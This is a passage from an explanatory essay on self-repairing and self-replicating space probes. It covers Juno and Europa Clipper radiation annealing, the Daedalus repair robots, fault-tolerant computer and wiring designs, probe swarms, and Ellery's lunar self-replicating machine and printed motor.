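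JunoCam's recovery counts as self-repair under the broad definition used here, since nobody touched the camera. But people noticed the damage, suspected its cause, chose the remedy and ordered the heating. A radio signal takes about 33 minutes to travel the 370 million miles to the spacecraft, so they had time to send commands and watch the results over several days.

Juno could have run the heater without help, but automating the decision to do so would have been much harder. Its software would have needed to distinguish a damaged camera from a difficult scene or a transmission error. It would also have needed permission to act on an uncertain diagnosis by heating the camera well above its usual temperature.

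### Planned annealing on Europa Clipper

NASA's Europa Clipper is on its way to Jupiter, where it will repeatedly fly past the moon Europa. In May 2024, five months before launch, its engineers learned that transistors like those on board had failed a radiation test after passing earlier tests by the vendor. By July, according to NASA, testing indicated that some of Clipper's transistors were likely to fail near Jupiter.

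*Europa Clipper Mission Update to CAPS* (Pappalardo and Larson, 2024) reports that the project found about 1,500 of these transistors in 200 uses. Engineers tested them at high, medium and low dose rates and assessed each use separately, because the same change in a transistor might disable one circuit and barely affect another. They concluded that the risk to the planned science was acceptably low.

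Part of the reason was that the transistors can anneal between flybys. According to SpaceNews, Clipper will receive its damaging dose during about one day of each 21-day orbit, and the transistors can recover during the rest. Heat speeds up this recovery, so the project decided to warm two instruments to room temperature after Europa flybys. It also decided to keep the radios on for less time near closest approach to limit the damage.

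Reports differ on how complete the recovery will be. SpaceNews says there will be more than enough time to repair the damage, but Scientific American quotes project manager Jordan Evans as saying that the transistors will "partially recover between flybys". Any damage that does not heal would accumulate. Suppose each flyby caused ten units of damage and nine of them healed before the next. After the 49 planned Europa flybys, a transistor would have 49 units of damage instead of 490, but it could still fail eventually.

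Some of the recovery periods will also be shorter than 20 days. The trajectory planned in October 2024 included two Europa flybys only 13.8 days apart.

The evidence from Clipper therefore supports the plan for its own transistors under test conditions, but the mission has not yet tried it at Jupiter. NASA (2026) reports that Clipper flew past Earth on 3 December 2026 to adjust its course, and it should arrive in April 2030. The spacecraft carries a "canary box" of sample transistors. Pirzada says in *Go Big and Go to Jupiter* that the box will warn operators if they may need to change how they use the spacecraft. Its readings should also provide some of the first regular measurements of damage and recovery in known parts near Jupiter.

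Engineers know when each Clipper flyby will happen and which instruments need heat, so they can schedule the heating like any other activity, and the spacecraft will not need to diagnose anything first.

### Replacing lost material

Some composites contain a liquid adhesive that can repair small cracks. In the mid-2000s, researchers at the University of Bristol studied such a material for the European Space Agency (ESA). They replaced a small share of its reinforcing fibres with hollow glass fibres filled with adhesive. When an impact cracked the material, the hollow fibres broke too, and the adhesive leaked into the crack. Once the adhesive hardened, the material regained much of its lost strength.

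The damage starts this repair, so the composite needs no sensor or computer. But each fibre can release its adhesive only once, so there may be none left to repair a second impact in the same place. Hollow fibres can also weaken the undamaged material. In space, the adhesive would have to stay liquid for years, then flow and harden in a vacuum and possibly in extreme cold. Filling a crack in a panel would not reconnect a cable or restore pressure to a tank that had already emptied.

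Soft materials can sometimes rejoin without a separate adhesive. Nanowerk's *Self-healing synaptic transistor recovers memory after damage* (2026) describes a flexible electronic device that recovered most of its electrical function and memory within a day of being cut in half. The device imitates a connection between brain cells, and its likely uses include electronics that work with living tissue. The test does not show that it would survive radiation, vacuum or the temperatures on a probe.

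A probe could replace larger losses if it had a robot to fit spare parts, or if it could make parts from raw material. Either would add machinery that could itself break down.

### From one component to a whole probe

Repairing one component may do little to improve a probe's chance of surviving its mission. Suppose a probe depends on ten subsystems, each with an independent 90 percent chance of lasting the mission. The chance that all ten last is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If one subsystem could repair itself perfectly, this would rise to only about 39 percent. Designers would have to protect the other nine as well, and a method that works on a transistor may be useless for a pump or a fuel tank.

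Repairs can also interfere with each other. JunoCam's heater warmed the whole camera, not just the suspected regulator. On a more crowded probe, heat that helped one part might harm its neighbour. Heating also takes power, and an old probe may have very little to spare. Laboratory researchers usually supply the electricity, decide when to start and keep the surroundings stable, so their tests leave out most of these conflicts.

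The repair system can fail as well. In the earlier example, two ideal spares gave a unit a 92 percent chance of surviving for one mean life. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the controller that switches to the spares is dead from the start. The overall chance of survival falls to

$$0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.2 \times 0.37 \approx 0.81$$

This assumes that the dead controller does not affect the working unit. If its failure also cuts off power to that unit, the chance falls to about 0.74. A repair system therefore has to do as little harm as possible when it breaks. The risk is real, since JPL has seen supposedly redundant systems fail to switch to their backups.

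STAR's designers protected the repair processor with voting and spares, but those depended on power switches and shared wiring. Because the designers could not keep adding layers of protection, they used extra components in the switches and wiring, and designed the switches to turn off after most internal failures. Any repair system eventually depends on parts it cannot replace, and designers can at best make those parts few, simple and durable.

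Avizienis and colleagues also considered extending STAR's methods to a whole spacecraft. In one example from Avizienis, the computer would detect an abnormal flow of fuel, shut down the engine and open an alternative valve. They concluded from a study of a simplified outer-planet spacecraft that fully automatic maintenance was feasible. The study showed that engineers could write the monitoring and repair procedures in enough detail to program them, but it did not test the procedures on a spacecraft with real faults.

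A convincing test would have to damage the sensors, power supply and repair controller as well as the parts they serve, without telling the software what had failed. It would also have to continue after the first repair, because a probe that has used a spare, emptied a healing fibre or annealed only part of its damage is less able to survive the next fault.

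## Design studies for probes that must last a century

The two Voyagers have worked for 49 years, but people on Earth made most of their difficult repairs. A probe to another star might have to work for 50 to 100 years with almost no help from Earth. In Patel's *NASA: A 60-Year Interstellar Trip Needs a "Self-Healing" Ship*, Steve Chien of JPL's Artificial Intelligence Group says that a craft able to run itself for 60 years would be unprecedented.

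Nobody has built a probe designed to last a century. A careful design study can check whether the parts of a plan fit together, estimate the probe's weight and identify the technology it needs that does not yet exist. It cannot show that the probe would work, because it relies on assumed failure rates and covers only anticipated kinds of failure.

### What a longer voyage changes

Spares accumulate radiation damage over decades even when they are switched off, and so does a whole probe in hibernation. *The Andromeda Study* (2017), for example, describes a very small craft that would hibernate for most of its trip to Alpha Centauri.

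Repair equipment ages too. *Research Programs Arising from 'Oumuamua Considered as an Alien Craft* (2021) treats an object that passed through the solar system in 2017 as if it were a spacecraft. Its repair tools, and the sensors and computer that direct them, might have to work after 100,000 years of inaction. The craft could recycle old parts, but it could not recover material that dust had knocked off its surface. A probe designed to last a century would still need a working fault detector, tool and power source, and a stock of material, when something broke.

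The people running a mission will also change over its lifetime. A presentation from the Keck Institute for Space Studies puts the delay between an interstellar probe's message and the answering command at 9 to 40 years. An engineer who joined a 75-year mission at 25 would be 100 when it arrived. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) chooses 75 years as a compromise between the length of a long career and that of a long life, and assumes that tools such as the internet will preserve knowledge of the mission. It also assumes, rather than demonstrates, that autonomous equipment can last 75 years, which "still seems short enough".

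### Daedalus and its wardens

Project Daedalus was the first detailed study of an interstellar probe. According to Freitas's *Xenology* (1979), members of the British Interplanetary Society began it in February 1973 and worked on it for four years, using only existing technology or what they considered reasonable extrapolations. *Remembering Project Daedalus* (Centauri Dreams, 2006) describes an uncrewed probe that would reach Barnard's Star in about 50 years at 12 percent of the speed of light. Because the probe could not slow down, it would spend only about 2.3 hours within one astronomical unit of the star, so it had to be in good order when it arrived.

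In two papers for Project Daedalus's 1978 report, T. J. Grant worked out how to keep the probe in working order. Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013) describes and quotes the papers. Grant wanted 99.99 percent of the components to survive to the end of the mission. One Apollo flight had two defects, a survival rate of 99.9999 percent, which implies about two million components. If Daedalus had as many, Grant's goal would allow 200 failures, an average of one every three months for 50 years.

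Grant calculated that the probe might have to carry up to 739 tonnes of extra mass if it could only replace failed parts. The project therefore chose to repair parts wherever possible. Two mobile robots called wardens, each weighing about five tonnes, would recover failed components, mend them in on-board workshops and return them to use. The probe would still need about 20 tonnes of spares. Together, the wardens and spares would weigh about 30 tonnes, excluding the workshops, or about a twenty-fifth of the mass needed for replacement alone. With a difference this large, repair would probably still require less mass even if the failure rates were moderately wrong, provided the wardens could do the work.

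Grant expected that work to be difficult. A warden might have to reach a component that had never failed before, diagnose a rare defect or invent a repair. Even a familiar failure could have unusual complications.

In one of Grant's examples, a structural beam cracks, and a warden could weld a strengthening plate over the weak part. But the plate might leave too little room to reach some unreliable replaceable units behind the beam. The computer would have to predict this before the welding began. It could then find another route to the units, repair the crack differently, or do both. A new route would also require a change to the wardens' software.

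The best choice would depend on when the crack appeared. In year 5, the units behind the beam would probably need attention again, so blocking access to them could be a serious mistake. In year 49, the plate might be the better choice even if it blocked access permanently. The computer would need good estimates of how likely each unit behind the beam was to fail in the time left.

Daedalus would also need an accurate record of every earlier repair. Livingstone, the diagnosis program on Deep Space 1, used a model of the hardware that engineers had written and checked before launch. Repairs would gradually make Daedalus differ from its builders' description, and its computer would have to update that description on its own. An error in one update could spoil a later repair.

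Grant recommended full autonomy for the wardens but let the main computer override them. An override could stop a warden from carrying out a bad plan, but it would let a faulty main computer interfere even when the warden's plan was good. The project also planned to send the wardens thousands of kilometres from the probe to do science. Centauri Dreams is reluctant to risk one of only two wardens that way. The concern seems justified, because if one were lost, the other would have no partner to repair it.

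*PROJECT ICARUS* (2010), which introduces a successor to Daedalus, addresses this weakness. It calls for repair during the flight so that the probe can carry fewer backup systems, but requires that no single device be essential to all repairs. The probe's computers would also have to isolate a fault before it spread.

Larger ships need more repairs. *World ships* (2020) covers huge crewed vessels that would travel for generations. In the model it uses, a reliability of 99.99 percent requires the crew or machines to replace three components a second, or about 95 million a year. A reliability of 85 percent requires one replacement every 20 seconds, or about 1.6 million a year.

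### An immune system for the computer

The wardens would depend on a working computer. Avizienis, one of the designers of the self-repairing STAR computer, returned to that problem in *The Hundred Year Spacecraft* (1999), and *Dependable Systems of the Future* (2004), also by Avizienis, describes the resulting design. The design starts from the observation that the recovery equipment in computers is often unprotected. In one commercial system, a backup could take over from a failing processor only if three hardware modules and four software modules were working, and none of the seven was protected against faults.

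Avizienis compares a computer's hardware to the body, its software to consciousness and the missing protection to the immune system. The immune system works without conscious direction, has elements throughout the body and its own communication network, and defends itself. Avizienis's protective layer would have the same properties. It consists of four kinds of small controller, or "node":

| Node | What it does | How the design protects it |
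|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Carries error signals from a processor and recovery commands back to it | Two copies check each other |
| Monitor | Looks up the right response in permanent memory | Three copies vote, with spares |
| Decision | Compares the results of processors doing the same work | Two copies check each other |
| Startup, shutdown and survival | Controls power, keeps the time and replaces failed monitors | Two or more self-checking pairs, with backup power |

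When a processor reports an error, its adapter alerts the monitor, which sends back a stored response. The monitor can also cut power to a processor and turn on a spare. No ordinary software runs in this layer, so a programming error elsewhere should not disable it. The exception is a command that processors can send to switch equipment off, which Avizienis notes needs special protection because it could shut down the whole system.

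The design also allows for design errors in the processors. A study of eight Intel processor models had found between 45 and 101 such errors by April 1999. Most caused trouble only in rare circumstances, but identical backups would share them. The decision nodes can therefore compare processors with independently designed hardware and software, an approach Boeing used in the 777's flight controls.

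The comparison with an immune system is limited because this layer has a fixed list of responses and a finite number of spares, while a body makes new cells and learns to recognise new infections. *The STAR-Guardian Network for the Protection of Long-Life Cyber-Physical Systems* (Avizienis, Avizienis and Avizienis, 2019) describes a later version built from a network of guard processors.

According to Avizienis, an electronic device with a projected failure rate of ten per billion hours would have a mean life of about 11,400 years. Without spares, it would have a 99 percent chance of lasting 114 years and a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,140. With three spares and a coverage of 0.99, meaning a 99 percent chance that each switch to a spare succeeds, the chance of lasting 1,140 years would rise to 99.89 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from failed switches.

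These figures are much less reassuring for a whole spacecraft. If a probe needed 1,000 such devices and had no spares, its chance of lasting 114 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With three spares for each device, the chance would be about 90 percent after 114 years and about one in three after 1,140 years. On a ship with two million parts that failed at this rate, one would fail about every two days during a 50-year voyage.

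The calculation also treats the failure rate as constant. Engineers could estimate a rate this low by running 10,000 chips for 14 months and seeing one fail, but they would learn little about how often chips fail in their fiftieth year. Similarly, about one in a thousand 25-year-olds dies each year, and assuming that rate stayed constant would give an average human lifespan of about a thousand years.

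Chau, Sengupta and colleagues (2002) argue in *Ultra-long-life spacecraft for long duration space exploration missions* that wear is the main cause of failure in a very long-lived system, and that ordinary redundancy would therefore require far too many spares. They propose a stock of generic blocks that the probe can program to replace many different components. The blocks connect by radio because nobody can know beforehand which component each will replace.

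Suppose a probe has ten different components, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing. A conventional design would carry ten spares, one for each component. Three generic blocks would be enough 98.7 percent of the time, if the blocks did not fail. Wear weakens this advantage, because old components may start to fail together. The blocks could also share a design fault. In 2002, JPL was building a test system that could check whether the blocks took over correctly, but not whether they would still do so after a century.

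### Wiring that survives lost computers

A probe with many computers also needs working connections between them. The Right Stuff of Tahoe (1999), a small Nevada company, announced in April that NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts would fund its president, Laurence LaForge, to study this problem for interstellar spacecraft. The study, *Architectures and Algorithms for Self-Healing Autonomous Spacecraft*, ran from May to October of that year.

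In *Graph-theoretic fault tolerance for spacecraft bus avionics*, LaForge and Korver (2000) treat the computers as points and the wires as lines between them. They look for the network with the fewest wires that keeps the remaining computers connected by short paths when any $f$ of the $n$ computers fail. Each computer needs at least $f+1$ wires, because otherwise the loss of all its neighbours could cut it off. Each wire joins two computers, so the network needs at least $n(f+1)/2$ wires.

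They compare networks built from rings (C-cubes) with networks built from groups in which every computer connects to every other (K-cubes). An example with 16 computers shows the difference. In the two middle rows, the computers form a four-by-four grid in which each row and each column is wired together.

| Wiring | Wires | Failures it always tolerates | Longest path before any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
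| One ring | 16 | 1 | 8 steps |
| Grid of rings (C-cube) | 32 | 3 | 4 steps |
| Grid of fully connected groups (K-cube) | 48 | 5 | 2 steps |
| Every computer to every other | 120 | Any number | 1 step |

LaForge and Korver prove that K-cubes can tolerate a larger proportion of failures than C-cubes, and that their paths stay close to the shortest possible as the network grows. The proof holds for a mission of any length, but it covers only whether the surviving computers can reach each other, not how quickly computers fail or whether the survivors can do the work.

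Gilster's *A Spacecraft that can Think for Itself* (2004) cites a figure of "as long as 600 years" from LaForge's study. If this is the spacecraft's lifetime, it must depend on assumed failure rates, because the wiring result includes no measure of time.

### Which probes need which abilities

The Explorer and the Philosopher are two of four probe types that Hein and Baxter distinguish by mission:

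| Type | Mission | What it must be able to build |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science plan written before launch, in a system with known properties | Predefined spare parts |
| Philosopher | Devise and test its own scientific ideas in unfamiliar conditions | Smaller probes or replicas, with limited use of local materials |
| Founder | Prepare a place for people to live | A habitat, with large-scale use of local resources |
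| Ambassador | Handle first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence | Nothing specified |

Hein and Baxter class Daedalus as an Explorer, the simplest type. But Grant's wardens would have to invent repairs for unforeseen faults, which is much harder than making predefined parts. A long voyage can therefore require open-ended problem-solving even when the science is routine. Hein and Baxter suggest giving advanced Explorers a 3D printer and a stock of raw material. This would widen the range of possible repairs, but the probe would still have to decide which one to make.

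Hein and Baxter estimate that a spacecraft with computing power similar to a human brain's would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes between 2050 and 2060. That is heavier than both wardens together, and the probe would also have to power the computer. They made the estimate in 2018 and assumed that computing would keep improving at the same rate. The estimate is for a computer that matches a brain, and software that could maintain a probe might need much less computing power. The robot's hands and sensors might also be harder to supply than its intelligence.

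Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* reports a more pessimistic review by Alex Ellery of Carleton University, who argues that current AI is unlikely to support a successful interstellar mission beyond a fast flyby that needs no repair. One reason is that neural networks need large amounts of training data, which will be scarce between the stars. This objection is weaker for large language models, which are not the review's main focus, because they can often adapt to a new task from a single example. However, nobody has yet shown that any AI system can maintain an ageing machine for decades while running on a computer that is also ageing.

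### Many cheap probes and no repair

Breakthrough Starshot is a plan to avoid most of these problems. A powerful laser on Earth would push gram-scale probes with reflective sails to about 20 percent of the speed of light. They would reach Proxima Centauri, 4.24 light-years away, in about 21 years, less than half the time the Voyagers have lasted. Nobody has built the laser yet. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) describes a similar mission concept in which each launch would take about eight minutes.

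Most of the cost is in the launch system, so each extra probe adds little to the total, as *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2018) points out. *Swarming Proxima Centauri* (2023) calculates that one launch a day for a year could deliver a working swarm of hundreds of probes or more. *The Andromeda Study* proposes sending several probes instead of building backup systems into each one.

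If each probe has a 5 percent chance of success and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 90 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{90} \approx 0.99$$

A 95 percent chance of failure would be unacceptable for a single large probe, but a swarm could tolerate it.

But one survivor may not be enough, because *Swarming Proxima Centauri* has the probes work together to send a brighter signal home. If at least ten of the 90 had to survive, the chance of success would be only about 1.4 percent.

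It matters even more that the probes fail independently. If a design fault made all 90 probes succeed or fail together, the swarm would have the same 5 percent chance of success as a single probe. Even a 20 percent chance of an error that ruins every probe would limit the swarm's chance of success to 80 percent, however many probes it had.

Some hazards in space threaten each probe independently, while others affect all of them. The Keck presentation estimates about one hit per square metre in 20 years from dust grains of a ten-billionth of a kilogram. A probe with a front of 100 square centimetres would therefore have about a 1 percent chance of such a hit, and extra probes are a good defence against that risk. The presentation also estimates that a six-light-year trip at 20 percent of light speed would wear away about a centimetre of aluminium. Every probe on the same route would suffer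 similar erosion, so if the shielding were too thin, it would be too thin on all of them.

Probes can also form a chain that relays data to Earth. Suppose a chain has 200 probes, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing. If it needs every probe, it has an 87 percent chance of breaking. *Relaying Swarms of Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2020) proposes that each probe should be able to skip a failed neighbour. The chain then breaks only if two adjacent probes fail, which has a chance of about 2 percent. This requires every probe to carry extra equipment for receiving and sending control messages.

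Avizienis proposed a chain of larger self-repairing spacecraft, with a new one leaving every few years. If too many neighbours failed, the craft ahead of the gap would slow down to close it, which would require a way to brake in interstellar space. Engineers could improve the design between launches. They would have much less chance to do this with a swarm launched within one year. News of the first arrival would reach Earth about 25 years after launch, when every other probe would already have been travelling for at least 24 years.

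## What self-replication would require

Once a swarm leaves Earth, every failure makes it smaller. A probe that could build complete copies of itself from local material could replace those losses and enlarge the swarm, but nobody has built one. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without logical contradiction. His scheme left aside the harder practical problem of making the parts.

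### A description that the machine both follows and copies

Von Neumann's machine has four components, as Ellery explains in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020):

- The *constructor* gathers material and builds whatever its instructions specify.
- The *copier* duplicates the instructions.
- The *controller* reads the instructions and directs the constructor and the copier.
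- The *description* contains the instructions for building a constructor, a copier and a controller.

To reproduce, the machine goes through three steps:

1. The controller follows the description, and the constructor builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the description symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
3. The machine puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then do the same.

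Without the copier, the machine could make things only by following instructions, so its description would need instructions for making the description, then instructions for making those instructions, and so on without end. Von Neumann's description covers only the other three components, and the copier duplicates it without having to interpret it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

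Von Neumann worked out self-replication in detail on a grid of cells, where each cell changes state according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Each cell had 29 possible states, and the self-copying pattern covered between 50,000 and 200,000 cells. The pattern showed that a machine can, in principle, build another as complex as itself. But a pattern on a grid builds a part by changing the states of cells, without having to mine ore, melt metal or use fuel.

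Most physical demonstrations have relied on a similar shortcut. One Lego robot followed lines on the floor to three stations, which joined prebuilt modules, including a complete computer, into a second robot. Ellery calls machines like this self-assembling rather than self-replicating. The RepRap 3D printer went further by making some of its own plastic parts, but it could not make its motors, electronics or metal rods, and it could not assemble itself.

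### Closure of matter, energy and information

*Closure* is the fraction of its own parts, materials or mass that a self-replicating system can make. *Vitamins* are the parts it cannot make and must bring or be sent. Full closure has three aspects:

- *Matter closure* means that the system can make all its materials and parts from what it finds, including the tools that make them.
- *Energy closure* means that it can collect at least as much energy as copying uses.
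- *Information closure* means that the instructions for a copy do not exceed what the system can store and process.

Improving one part of a self-replicating system can make another worse. A better alloy might need a new furnace, whose valves and sensors would need their own materials, tools and instructions. Ellery argues that each added part or material makes closure, the system's ability to produce everything it needs to copy itself, exponentially harder to achieve, so designers should use as few kinds of parts and materials as possible.

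A closure percentage also depends on what the designer counts. Suppose a probe can make all but 50 of its 1,000 kinds of part, and those 50 are light electronic ones. Its closure might be 95 percent by kind of part and 99 percent by mass, yet it could not make a working copy without importing the other 50. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (Ellery, 2025) instead uses ratios of physical output to input. In a simple version of that measure, a probe with 70 percent closure by mass yields 3.3 kilograms of new probe for every kilogram it imports, and a probe with 96 percent closure yields 25.

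### How far a stock of vitamins goes

If a probe has mass $m$ and closure $c$ by mass, each copy needs $m(1-c)$ of vitamins. A stock of mass $S$ is therefore enough for

$$N = \frac{S}{m(1-c)}$$

copies. A 100-kilogram probe with 70 percent closure needs 30 kilograms of vitamins per copy, so a stock of 3,000 kilograms buys 100 copies. With 96 percent closure, it needs only 4 kilograms, and the same stock buys 750.

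The improvement is less impressive if the aim is exponential growth. Suppose every probe makes one copy in each round, so the population doubles.

| Closure | Vitamins per copy | Copies from 3,000 kg | Full doublings, starting from one probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 kg | 100 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 kg | 300 | 8 |
| 96% | 4 kg | 750 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 kg | 3,000 | 11 |

Raising closure, the share of a probe that can be made from local materials, from 70 to 96 percent multiplies the number of copies by 7.5, but that is only about three more doublings. Growth stops when the supply of parts that can't be made locally runs out, even if ore and sunlight remain.

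*What the Comments Taught Me* (Marinko, 2026) uses the same division but describes the result as a number of generations. The result is actually the number of copies, which is much larger than the number of generations when the population doubles each generation.

The formula also makes replication look easier than it is. It assumes that the stock contains the right mixture of parts, but cameras for 100 probes and radios for 60 are enough for only 60 complete probes. If the probes use spares from the stock for repairs, fewer remain for copies. The stock in this example also weighs 30 times as much as the probe, so something has to carry it and deliver the right parts to each new copy.

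### From a lunar factory to a suitcase-sized probe

The best-known engineering study of a self-replicating machine is NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1980). As Ellery describes it, a 100-tonne factory on the Moon would build another 100 tonnes of factory each year. Robots would melt the ground into a basalt floor and strip-mine the surrounding soil. Chemical plants would extract metals with hydrofluoric acid, and workshops would cast and sinter them into parts for other robots to assemble. A canopy of solar cells 120 metres across would supply about 2 megawatts.

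About a tenth of the inventory would come from Earth, including electronics, motors, ball bearings and precision instruments. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) gives the assumed closure as 90 to 96 percent. If those figures are by mass, each copy would need 4 to 10 tonnes of parts from Earth. After five annual doublings there would be 32 factories, and the next round of copying would need 128 to 320 tonnes of these parts.

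In the same year, Robert Freitas, who also worked on the NASA study, published a design for a self-replicating interstellar probe called REPRO. It adapted the Daedalus starship to deliver a "seed" factory of about 443 tons, according to Surf Wiki. hackers.pub's *Von Neumann Probe* reports that the seed would spend 500 years building a full industrial complex before making new probes. A long build-up makes sense where no vitamins can arrive from home, because the factory has to create the industries that make them. But the factory's machines would have to maintain themselves for those 500 years, ten times as long as Daedalus's planned flight.

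Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, object that such large designs lack a concrete system architecture. They start with a small probe and estimate how much of it could be copied with existing or near-term technology. A robotic arm would collect metal powder from a metallic asteroid. The probe would mix the powder with an organic binder, print parts from this "metal clay" and heat them to burn off the binder and fuse the metal. The arm would then assemble the parts. The binder would come from carbon-rich asteroids, so the probe might have to visit two kinds of asteroid.

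The probe would weigh 70 kilograms. It would make 47 kilograms of each copy and bring the other 23, including computers, sensors, radios and rolls of solar cells. That is 67 percent closure, which Borgue and Hein round to 70 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the 47 kilograms appear to include all 40 kilograms of mining equipment and the whole 5-kilogram printer, but Borgue and Hein separately list the wiring and electrical parts of both as coming from Earth.

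They calculate that launching this probe with a stock of vitamins becomes cheaper than launching ordinary probes after about 17 copies. Small changes in mass change this number a lot. An ordinary probe would weigh 25 kilograms. If each copy needs 23 kilograms of vitamins, copying saves only 2 kilograms per probe, and it takes about 23 copies to make up for the first probe's extra 45 kilograms. With closure of exactly 70 percent, each copy needs 21 kilograms, and the number falls to about 11 copies. The saving per copy is small because most of what the replicating probe makes is mining and printing equipment, which an ordinary probe does not need.

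Borgue and Hein leave out development costs and do not say how long their probe would take to copy itself. Operators on Earth would still handle some of the navigation, and the probe could not leave the solar system because it relies on sunlight.

Ellery's lunar machine is the most ambitious about closure, because it would make nearly everything on site, including the electronics.

| Design | Starting mass | Closure | Copying time | Imports |
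|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | About 90% (Ellery) or 90–96% (Marinko) | 1 year | Electronics, motors, bearings, precision instruments |
| REPRO | Seed factory of 443 tons | Complete copy intended | 500 years to build up its industry | The seed factory |
| Borgue and Hein's probe | 70 kg | 67% by mass | Not given | Computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, wiring |
| Ellery's lunar machine | About 10 tonnes | Nearly 100% intended | 3–6 months | Salt |

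All four are designs on paper. Ellery's team has also built some of the components.

### Ellery's case for simpler technology

In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery argues that a machine can replicate itself if designers give up modern performance. The argument starts with the electric motor. A lathe, a pump, a drill, a rover and a 3D printer are all motors in different arrangements, with sensors and a controller. A system that can make motors, sensors and controllers and join them to a structure can therefore make most of the machines it needs.

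Iron would be the main material. Hydrogen at 900 °C extracts it from ilmenite, a common lunar mineral:

$$\text{FeTiO}_3 + \text{H}_2 \to \text{Fe} + \text{TiO}_2 + \text{H}_2\text{O}$$

Splitting the water returns the hydrogen for reuse. Adding a little silicon makes the iron suitable for motor cores, tungsten makes it hard enough for cutting tools, and nickel and cobalt make an alloy for wire. The machine might have to drill for the tungsten, nickel and cobalt, which would come from the remains of iron asteroids that hit the Moon. It would insulate the wires with silicone, which needs less of the Moon's scarce carbon than ordinary plastics do.

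A modern chip factory costs about $10 billion and uses some 30 physical and chemical processes, so Ellery replaces chips with vacuum tubes. These control a current of electrons from a heated surface, and they need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. They resist radiation, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. The printer would make a small neural circuit for each task instead of a general-purpose computer. In a test by Ellery's team, a circuit with two artificial neurons steered a desktop robot around obstacles.

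The same few devices would do many jobs. Tube technology could also turn heat into electricity, amplify radio signals and produce the electron beam for a metal printer. Motors could spin flywheels to store energy for the lunar night. This reuse would reduce the number of materials, tools and instructions needed, which helps with all three aspects of closure.

This case is strong in that it relies mostly on devices that already work, or once worked, in ordinary industry, and avoids the most difficult vitamin, the microchip. But even if each process works, one machine may not be able to make the equipment for all of them. Ellery sees no fundamental obstacle but expects organisation, control, throughput and logistics to be as challenging as the components.

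The economic argument also depends on almost perfect closure. Ellery assumes that delivery to the Moon costs $2 million per kilogram, so a one-tonne seed would cost $2 billion. Spread over 1,000 copies, that is $2,000 per kilogram of machinery, and over a million copies it is $2. These figures exclude the cost of delivering imported parts. At 90 percent closure, imports would add $200,000 per kilogram of machinery, and at 99 percent they would add $20,000, however many copies there were. For the cost to fall to $2 per kilogram, a one-tonne machine could import no more than a gram.

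Ellery's own design would probably exceed that limit. Making silicone requires chlorine, which is scarce on the Moon, so salt would have to come from Earth. The machine would recycle its salt, but each new machine would need its own supply. Ellery presents this dependence as a safety feature, because people could stop runaway growth by withholding salt. It also means that the machine could not reproduce indefinitely without shipments from Earth.

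### Time, energy and memory

Ellery's 10-tonne design from 2020 extracts metals mainly by electrolysis in molten calcium chloride at 950 °C. Ellery bases the copying time on the energy needed to extract aluminium on Earth, about 350 megajoules per kilogram. For 10 tonnes and a 1-megawatt supply, this gives

$$\frac{10{,}000 \text{ kg} \times 350 \text{ MJ/kg}}{1 \text{ MW}} = 3.5 \text{ million seconds} \approx 40 \text{ days}$$

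so Ellery calls a copying time of three to six months conservative.

The energy figure looks reasonable. NASA's factory would use 2 megawatts for a year to make 100 tonnes, which is about 630 megajoules per kilogram, or half that if it worked only in daylight. But most of the Moon is dark for two weeks at a time, so 40 days of solar heating would take about 80 calendar days, leaving little slack in a three-month schedule. The machine would also have to finish about 110 kilograms of parts a day, and Ellery says the main limitation of 3D printing is that it is slow and makes one piece at a time.

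Memory could be a worse problem. NASA's factory needed to store about 300 gigabits. Ellery proposes magnetic core memory, an old technology that stores each bit in a small magnetic ring. If the machine made 1,000 rings every second, making 300 billion would take nine and a half years. A simpler machine would need fewer instructions, and printing a circuit for each task would save more memory, but Ellery's design would have to need far less memory than NASA's to copy itself in months. Importing a few memory chips would solve the problem but add another vitamin.

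Ellery is less optimistic about the software and has argued that current AI is unlikely to support an interstellar mission that needs repairs. A self-replicating probe would also have to run a mine, a chemical plant and a workshop.

### The printed motor

In 2016, Ellery's team was still trying to print a complete motor. Ellery expected to have a fully working one within a few months, according to the Space.com article *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025) describes the eventual result.

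The team printed the rotor from plastic filled with iron particles, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the magnets. The coils were the hardest part. Conductive plastic overheated, so the team cut strips from copper foil with a craft cutter and wound them around the rotor by hand. Thin strips broke, and wider ones left room for only 17 turns on each pole. The motor ran at about 700 revolutions per minute, which the team considered too poor for practical use.

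With the same ordinary copper wire and number of turns as a commercial motor, the team's version with a printed rotor and magnets reached 54 percent of the commercial motor's speed. The printed coils were therefore a large part of the problem, and drawing the wire instead of printing it could help.

The experiment shows that people can print the parts of a working motor. It is weak evidence that a machine could make one on the Moon, because the team bought its materials, used three printing methods and assembled everything by hand. The magnets also contained neodymium, and Ellery had concluded in 2016 that making such magnets from lunar material was unrealistic. A lunar motor could use electromagnets instead. The team built a motor of that kind too, but it needed more coils.

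Ellery has been much more confident than these results justify. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) describes how an interstellar probe might copy itself from asteroid material and calls the technology "under development and imminent". In 2026 SpaceX also spoke of self-replicating spacecraft and factories on the Moon. These statements are ambitions, not evidence that anyone can build a fully self-replicating machine.

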